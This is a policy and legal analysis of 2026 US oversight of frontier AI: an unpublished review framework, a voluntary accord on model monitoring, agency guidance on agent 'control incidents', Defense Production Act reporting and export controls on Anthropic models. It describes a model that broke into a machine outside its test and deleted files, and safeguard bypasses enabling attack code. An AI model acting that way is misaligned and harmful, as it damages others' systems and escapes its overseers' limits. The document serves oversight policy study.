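### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

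Officials then told a handful of companies that they wouldn't publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some people in the industry worried that firms outside the meeting wouldn't volunteer for a process they knew so little about. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's list of open questions included which models it covers and who can read it.

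Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the review covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. If that is right, the open-weights finding falls outside the framework both because it concerns biology and because the company plans to release the model's weights. The exemption would be hard to justify on safety grounds, since the government can't recall published weights. It might be meant to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but without the text this is a guess.

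According to the same account, the government hosts models in secure environments during the review, and the developer's own employees face limits on using them for 30 days. These limits would matter for the unreleased-model finding because they would restrict a model's use inside the company, but they would apply only to a company that had chosen to take part. A participant might also take on contractual duties by signing an access agreement with the government, though outsiders can't tell whether the framework requires such an agreement.

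No published text shows whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments. Section 3 of the order doesn't mention foreign governments, but it puts the government's 30-day review before release to "other trusted partners". If officials count AISI as one of those partners, AISI would have to wait until that review ended. This reading fits the White House's request in September to hold new models back from AISI. Britain regained access in October, which suggests that the framework allows some sharing or that officials can waive its rules.

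American agencies may also have difficulty sharing their findings with AISI. The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms that protect the developer. Those terms could prevent the NSA or CAISSI from disclosing what their review found unless the developer agreed.

### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Microsoft does, however, have a testing agreement with CAISSI.

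The companies promised four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members is then to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

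The first layer covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so the accord is wider than the NSA's benchmark. The signatories therefore promised to monitor the danger in the open-weights finding. But the accord doesn't give the government a right to see the auditors' reports or to delay a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. A company might be able to use AISI as its outside evaluator, but if it disputed AISI's finding, its own board committee would decide what to fix.

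The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", isn't legally enforceable. A company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the President's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission might use its existing powers over business practices to treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

### The October guidance on incidents

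On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their instructions. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits or security measures its operator has set. The unreleased-model finding fits this definition well, because the model broke into a machine outside the exercise and deleted files. The guidance recommends that the company shut down the run, pause similar agents, preserve the model's weights and logs, and tell the owner of the machine. It also recommends that the company share what happened with CAISSI and the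 NSA after making any legally required reports.

All of this is advice, so the company's leadership decides whether the risk is low enough to start again, and no agency has to approve the decision. The deployed-model finding would probably not count as a control incident. The guidance treats an action as instructed if an adversary's prompt caused it, so a model that writes attack code for a user who bypassed its safeguards is acting on instructions.

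The guidance could still affect companies through the courts. The National Law Review summary predicts that the guidance's practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If a developer ignored them and its agent damaged someone else's network, the victim could cite the guidance in a lawsuit as evidence of carelessness. That gives developers a financial reason to follow the guidance, but it doesn't give CAISI the power to enforce it.

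AISI is also part of the intended audience because it evaluates agents. Its July 2026 test, in which agents acted on the live internet, would probably have produced control incidents under this definition. The American guidance doesn't bind a British institute, but following it might help reassure the officials who questioned AISI's access to new models.

### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

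The administration describes its framework as voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. A company can have good reasons to take part, since the NSA may find flaws that the company missed and the government is a large customer. OpenAI also publicly criticised the June process while going along with it, which suggests that it wasn't too frightened to disagree. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reported that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued in September for enforcing existing laws when products fail instead of regulating them before release.

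Conner thinks the label "voluntary" is misleading. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps amount to one. The government sets secret standards, influences who gets early access and gives the "green light" for wider release. It has also shown what it can do to a company through the export order against Anthropic.

People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the phrase "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" about a White House request to Anthropic over Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which quotes Ball, notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request.

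In October Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. This gave the critics more evidence, because threatening companies that don't cooperate is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary arrangement. The reason for restricting a model should be the danger it poses, not whether its developer cooperates. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said his statement could amount to jawboning, which means using threats to get a result that officials haven't ordered through a legal process. The Constitution limits jawboning, but a company would usually have to sue to enforce the limit.

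The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also warned that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers not to take part. Yet by the firm's account, Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with officials to reduce the risks, and they restricted the model anyway. With a real licence, a developer would know the standard it had to meet, could rely on the decision, and could usually appeal. The current arrangement may put similar pressure on developers without those protections.

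Some critics of the arrangement want the government to have more formal power. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argues that the Anthropic episode showed the voluntary approach failing, and that the country needs the kind of body the order was written to avoid. It warns that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

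The administration is right about the law, because a developer that skips the review breaks no federal licensing rule. But the critics have the better case about how the system works in practice for the largest developers of closed models, because a senior official has openly linked export controls to cooperation. Their evidence comes from a few events over a few months, though, and supports few conclusions about smaller companies.

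Messages between officials and OpenAI before 26 June could provide more evidence. If officials mentioned export controls, or told the company it could not launch until they agreed, the request was close to an order. If they explained a specific security concern and left the decision to OpenAI, the administration's description is more accurate. Several senators have asked the administration for information about the framework, and Congress could also request these records through a hearing.

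The text of the framework would also help, especially what it says about day 31, when the review period has ended. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that a company should then be allowed to release its model unless officials name a legal power to stop it and give their reasons. A framework with that rule would resemble the 1938 drug law. If companies have to wait for approval, the framework would resemble the drug law since 1962, except that Congress never passed the framework.

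De Mooy also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. These would show whether any company had released a model against official advice. She notes that, days after the order was signed, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, so the figures would be especially useful.

The most direct test of whether the framework is voluntary would be for a company to release a covered model without offering it for review. If the government did nothing, that would be good evidence that it is. If the government imposed export controls because AISI and CAISSI had both confirmed a serious danger, that could be an ordinary use of an existing power. If neither had found a serious problem, the controls would look like punishment for refusing the review.

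## Reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, and their end in 2025

Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the Commerce Department required companies training the largest AI models to report safety-test results and other information. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but he could not revoke the statute, and the government could use it in future to demand a British test finding.

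### The power to collect information

Section 705 of the DPA entitles the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony if he thinks this necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. The power includes studies of how well the country's "industrial base" can meet defence needs.

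If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be small for a large AI developer, but the prison term might worry its executives.

Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and confirm that no federal or "other responsible agency" already has adequate data. A developer could argue that AISI is such an agency and that its report is enough. That argument looks weak if the US government has only a summary of the British test, because the government would still lack the company's own results.

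Section 705 also bars officials from disclosing information that a company hands over and asks to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. British testers who worry about freedom-of-information requests might therefore prefer a US agency to get the details from the developer under this section.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian technology, regularly uses section 705 to survey industries, usually about supply. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defence industry.

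### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large models trained on broad data that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such a capability counted even if it had safeguards to prevent its use.

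These companies had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the models' results in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous uses, and what the company had done in response

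Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The Secretary could define which models and clusters were large enough to be reported. Until she did, the order set the threshold for models at 10^26 operations, or calculations, in total during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a much smaller specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. A cluster had to be reported if it was in one data centre, had fast enough connections between its machines, and could theoretically reach 10^20 operations a second.

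A company running a cluster at 10^20 operations a second would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs don't keep every chip at its theoretical maximum, and at 40% of that maximum the same run would take about 29 days. A biology model on a cluster a thousand times smaller would reach its lower threshold in the same time.

The general threshold was high for 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore mostly concerned the next generation of models. The amount of computation used in training is also only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, since developers can improve a model's hacking skills after training by giving it better tools or more time to reason.

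### The first survey and the rule that BIS never finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out its first survey in early 2024. On 29 January the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report on them, especially on safety tests. BIS didn't publish the answers, so outsiders can't tell how many companies replied or whether any reported a serious danger.

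In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to make the reporting regular. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added the duty to the bureau's existing rules on industry surveys. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explained that companies would have had to file quarterly reports and answer the bureau's questions. The reports would have covered any training run above 10^26 operations that a company was conducting or planned to start within six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the questions.

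According to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024), those questions could cover cybersecurity and red-team results, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks. BIS expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies". In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, Hinckley Allen warned that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, and expected a final rule within months.

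Trump ended this work after returning to office. He revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, and according to CIO Dive, he considered the reporting requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. BIS announced no second survey of AI developers. It also never finalized its proposed rule, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect.

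### Would a company have had to report a British finding?

If the order were still in force and a developer held a copy of AISI's report, the order would probably cover the developers in all three example findings, because they build the kind of large model it described. The models would also qualify if they passed the training threshold. Keeping a model inside the company wouldn't exempt it, because the order applied to "developed" models, whether or not they were released.

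AISI's work would count as red-teaming, which the order defined as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Most AISI tests fit this definition well.

The next condition, that the red-team tests be "based on guidance developed by NIST", is harder to meet. The order didn't say who had to run the tests, so a British test could have qualified if AISI had followed NIST's guidance. But NIST had published only drafts of its guidance on managing misuse of these models when Trump revoked the order, and AISI had its own methods.

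Until NIST finished its guidance on red-team testing, a temporary clause applied. It covered the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on certain subjects. AISI conducted the British test, so on the most natural reading the company didn't have to report it. The government could have argued that a company helps conduct a test when it supplies the model and assists the testers, but that is a strained reading of "conducted". If the company had repeated AISI's test to check it, however, it would have had to report its own result.

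The subjects listed in the temporary clause would have covered all three findings. They included software vulnerabilities and the tools to exploit them, which fits the deployed-model finding, and lowering the barrier to biological weapons for people outside governments, which fits the open-weights finding. The unreleased model broke into a machine and deleted files, which probably counts as using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events". That phrase is vague, but it seems to have been written for a model that acts instead of just answering questions.

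A company also had to describe the measures it had taken in connection with its tests. If it mentioned a fix prompted by AISI, BIS would have had a reason to ask what had gone wrong. But BIS couldn't have relied on this to learn of a British warning, particularly if the company disputed the finding and hadn't fixed anything.

The proposed rule would have closed most of this gap. It would have let BIS ask for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security, and this would have covered a British report no matter who ran the test. But BIS would have had to ask a question that covered the report, and a 30-day deadline to answer would have been too long if the model's weights were due to be published in a week.

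BIS could have avoided these problems by demanding AISI's report from the developer. Section 705 isn't limited to tests that a company runs itself, so an official who knew the report existed could have ordered the developer to produce it, if the demand had a proper purpose. A confidentiality clause in the contract with AISI generally wouldn't have excused the developer from obeying a federal subpoena.

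Neither the order nor the proposed rule gave BIS the power to approve, delay or withdraw a model. A developer could have reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons and published the weights the next day without breaking the reporting rules. The penalties were for failing to report, not for building a dangerous model. The reports would have better informed BIS when it decided whether to use its separate export-control powers, but it would still have had to satisfy the conditions of those laws.

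### The dispute over civilian AI

Critics of the order doubted that section 705 covered ordinary reporting about commercial AI. They had a reasonable argument, because the section's first sentence ties the collection of information to administering or enforcing the DPA. The order didn't ask AI developers to produce anything for the military or offer them money under the Act, so it was hard to see which part of the DPA the reports would help officials administer.

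The critics could also distinguish an industry's capacity from the safety of its products. A study of whether American factories can make enough missile parts plainly assesses the industrial base, but a test of whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a virus looks more like consumer protection or policing. A study also normally ends, whereas a duty to report "on an ongoing basis" has no obvious end.

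The critics' concern about scope goes beyond AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime mobilisation law into a general tool for intervening in the economy by expanding what counts as national defence. He mainly objects to subsidies for favoured industries, but the same objection applies to compulsory reports. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* also notes that shifts in the Act's use over time raise questions for Congress about its scope.

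The government's best reply is the second sentence of section 705, which expressly includes industrial-base studies in the power to collect information, so officials don't need to have started a production programme first. The Congressional Research Service lists industrial base assessments among the Act's authorities in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The power applies to "any person", not only defence contractors. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure, so it would cover many cyberattacks.

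BIS relied on this link when it proposed the rule. The stated aims included national security and the competitiveness of the defence industrial base, according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. If weapons makers and the armed forces use a model, its reliability affects how well industry can support them. Officials can't assess that by counting chips alone. An industry can also change quickly, and the section doesn't forbid officials from repeating a study every quarter.

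On balance, the Act's text supports a focused survey of companies whose models the military uses or may soon need. It less clearly supports a permanent reporting duty on every developer above a training threshold, including those that sell only to consumers. The government's case is stronger than in 2023 because the military now depends more on commercial models. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order, so a company that received a new demand could still challenge it.

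### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps extending it. It lapsed in October 2025, and a law passed in November revived it until 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorisation act then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress extended the Defense Production Act again in a temporary funding law, H.R. 6500. Section 2004 of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the Act's expiry date from September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, as the National Law Review reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The Act needs another extension to continue after the December deadline.

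Congress had several ways to extend the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed a large year-end package, another short extension into early 2027, and a mixture of the two as options. The defence authorisation bill was another possible route, but its future was still uncertain on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA by five years and change some of its powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

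Section 705 might remain in effect if the Act lapses, because it lets the President collect information "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Act's expiry clause covers Title VII, which includes section 705, and exempts only a few sections. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four exempt sections across the whole Act, and section 705 isn't one of them.

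The two provisions are hard to reconcile. The government could argue that the two-year period would have no purpose if the power ended with the rest of the Act. A company could reply that Congress knew how to exempt a section and didn't exempt this one. A court might compromise by letting officials investigate how companies had carried out earlier orders but not start a new programme of AI reporting. An agency that wanted information about a British finding would have a much stronger legal position if it asked while the Act was in force.

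### Bringing the reports back

While the Act is in force, a President could restore the reporting with a new executive order. Trump revoked Biden's instructions to the Commerce Department, but Congress hasn't removed the power they relied on. A new order could also fill a gap in Biden's by requiring companies to hand over the results of tests by outside bodies, including foreign governments.

BIS might not need a new order, because it already has rules for industrial-base surveys and could send AI developers a questionnaire under them, though it would be unwise to do so against the President's wishes. A demand to one company about one British finding would be even quicker, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires clearance from the White House budget office only when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies.

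Quarterly reporting would take longer to set up if BIS wanted a formal rule, because the DPA normally requires at least 30 days for public comment. Officials can waive this requirement in urgent circumstances. A company could still ask a court to decide whether section 705 covers the information.

A compulsory report wouldn't contradict Executive Order 14409's exclusion of mandatory licensing, because a company can report on a model without needing permission to release it. But it would change the administration's voluntary approach. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. A demand under section 705 could fill some of those gaps. Other federal agencies also have their own powers to demand information.

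### Could the government use the Act to restrict a model?

Title I of the DPA gives the President a stronger power than section 705 does. Under section 101, reproduced in FEMA's *Defense Production Act 2018* (2020), he can require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before its other work. For instance, the Pentagon can make a supplier deliver missile parts before civilian aircraft parts. This power gets the government something it needs, but it isn't designed to keep a dangerous product from everyone else.

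The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 shows the difference. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

News organisations reported that officials had threatened to invoke the DPA if Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed in a statement on 26 February that the department had threatened to use the DPA to force the company to remove its safeguards. He said the department had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the two threats contradicted each other because the label implied that Claude was a danger, while using the DPA implied that it was essential to national security.

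In his public ultimatum, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell threatened to end the partnership and apply the supply-chain label, but didn't mention the DPA. The evidence for the DPA threat is therefore Amodei's account and press reports of what officials said, not a formal order. After the deadline passed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

A priority order probably couldn't have forced Anthropic to change its model. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms and that it didn't sell a version of Claude without them. The government might have answered that the Act lets the President override a company's terms when national defence requires it. In any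 case, the government made the threat to get a model's restrictions loosened, whereas a British warning would be a reason to tighten them.

In response to the deployed-model finding, an official might try to use a priority order indirectly, by ordering so much of the company's computing capacity that little remained for ordinary customers. But the government would need a real defence use for that capacity. A court would probably be suspicious of a purchase made just to stop other people using the service, and the company could keep serving customers by renting more computers.

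Section 101 also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, which comes closer to a power to restrict. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to control exports of masks, gloves and other protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials could hold a shipment and decide whether to keep it for domestic use. FEMA stopped sales that companies wanted to make because Americans were short of the equipment, not because it was dangerous.

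The Act makes this reasoning hard to apply to a model. The President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. Computer chips might meet these conditions during a shortage. A finished model almost certainly wouldn't, since a company can copy its weights at very little cost. H.R. 7688, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would limit such control to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days.

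The Defense Production Act addresses shortages, so it is a poor fit for blocking the publication of a model's weights, where the danger is that too many people will have the model. The Act once gave the President a broader power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

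## Export control, and the order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government is known to have forced released AI models out of use only once, through export control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use two of its newest models, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone.

The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the government control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve a foreign military or a weapons programme. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These include a list of controlled items, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends mostly on the destination country. Most unlisted items need no licence unless the buyer or the intended use is restricted.

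BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters take effect immediately, with no public comment period, and that BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). One department can therefore act on a warning within a day, which is valuable if the warning is right and urgent.

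### From the launch to the lifting

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

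The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before sending either model to any destination in the world, or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. Under the EAR, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The term also covers foreign companies and governments. Some of Anthropic's employees were foreign persons under this definition.

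Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Its older models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would obey but called the episode a misunderstanding. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and that the directive had not followed such a process.

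Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

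On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

### Two accounts of the trigger

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed about a day later, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

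David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, which he believed could make a cyber weapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, he said, and when the company refused, the administration turned to export controls as a last resort.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique had exposed a few known software vulnerabilities and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

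Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an outside expert who read the Amazon report partly supports it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report, but she wasn't speaking for the company.

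The government has published much less to support its version. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI. It is unclear from the reported testimony whether CAISI had tested the Amazon technique before Lutnick signed the letter. CAISI did test Fable's old and new safeguards at some point before the controls ended, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to go offline.

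In the government's favour, Anthropic trained a new filter while the order was in force that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, a drawback Anthropic accepted. Anthropic might have made the same fix without an order, but Sacks complained that it had declined to.

Reporters also suggested other motives for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

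A British finding may have contributed to the order. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a claim by SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, that the order was linked to a statement by the head of AISI's red team. Four days before the order, the team's head reportedly said that AISI had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass of Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. The evidence is weak because it is secondhand and the same article gets the date of the models' return wrong. The statement itself is plausible, since AISI had tested Fable before its launch. But Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal bypass, and neither Sacks nor Kessler is on record as citing AISI.

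### An outside tip and no standard of proof

The exact trigger is unclear, but a report from outside the government was enough to start the process. The report came from Amazon, which had no official role in testing Anthropic's models and sells AI models of its own, so a British report could start the process too.

It is much harder to say how strong a finding has to be. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests models but that no published standard connects a test result with a restriction. He describes two ways to set one. Officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something other models don't, which is the standard Anthropic used to argue its case, or they could act whenever a model has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. Restricting a capability that is already available everywhere achieves little, but if the government waits for proof of a new danger,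 it may act too late to contain it.

For an official worried about capability alone, AISI's deployed-model finding would only need to show that customers can get working attack code. An official who wanted proof of added risk would also need AISI to run the same tasks on rival models and on free ones. AISI would be wise to include that comparison anyway, because Anthropic produced one within hours of the June order and any other developer would do the same.

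Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June to explain the standard he had applied. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked who had carried out the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June. The second letter to Anthropic, sent that day, said only that the company had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place.

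Anthropic has since proposed a standard for judging bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. A developer's own standard shouldn't decide when the government acts, and Anthropic based its defense in June on the first criterion. But the four criteria are sensible, and AISI could address all of them in a report.

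Anthropic also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly when someone identifies a significant bypass. If AISI reported one to the company, the US government should learn of it even if AISI's own message arrived late. The promise is voluntary, and Anthropic would decide what counts as significant.

The lack of a standard also makes a political motive hard to rule out. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. An official who acts on a British finding against one company should expect to be asked why its rivals aren't restricted too, and would need a better answer than Commerce gave in June.

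### What Commerce would have had to prove

Commerce never had to defend the order's legal basis in court. It would have had to show that the EAR cover AI models, that letting a foreigner use one over the internet is an export, and that a provision allowed it to impose the licence requirement by letter. As authority for the letter, Lutnick cited a section of ECRA on emerging technology and a rule in the EAR on foreign military intelligence.

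Either provision could support some kind of letter, but only if the regulations cover the model and its use counts as an export, so these two conditions matter most for any future order.

### Is a model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology to include information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Blueprints and chemical processes are ordinary examples. A model's weights fit this definition fairly well because they are information needed to run it. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest target for export control.

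In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, though the law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, describes this as a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, BIS wasn't applying the entry in June 2026, and Lutnick didn't rely on it.

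This history is less damaging to the government than it looks, because Commerce didn't need the Diffusion Rule to write to Anthropic about its weights. An "is informed" letter under the military-intelligence rule can cover any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the Commerce Control List.

But Lutnick named the models themselves in his letter, and most foreign customers never receive the weights. Mayer Brown says this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, when the word did not refer to chatbots. The firm also points out that technology must be necessary for another item, and Lutnick didn't specify which item Fable 5 was necessary for.

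Commerce's best reply is that a model's answer could itself be technology if it gives a user information needed to build or operate a controlled cyber tool. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* defends this reading, arguing that the definition of technology depends on what the information is for, and that a schematic is equally useful to an adversary whether an engineer or a machine drew it.

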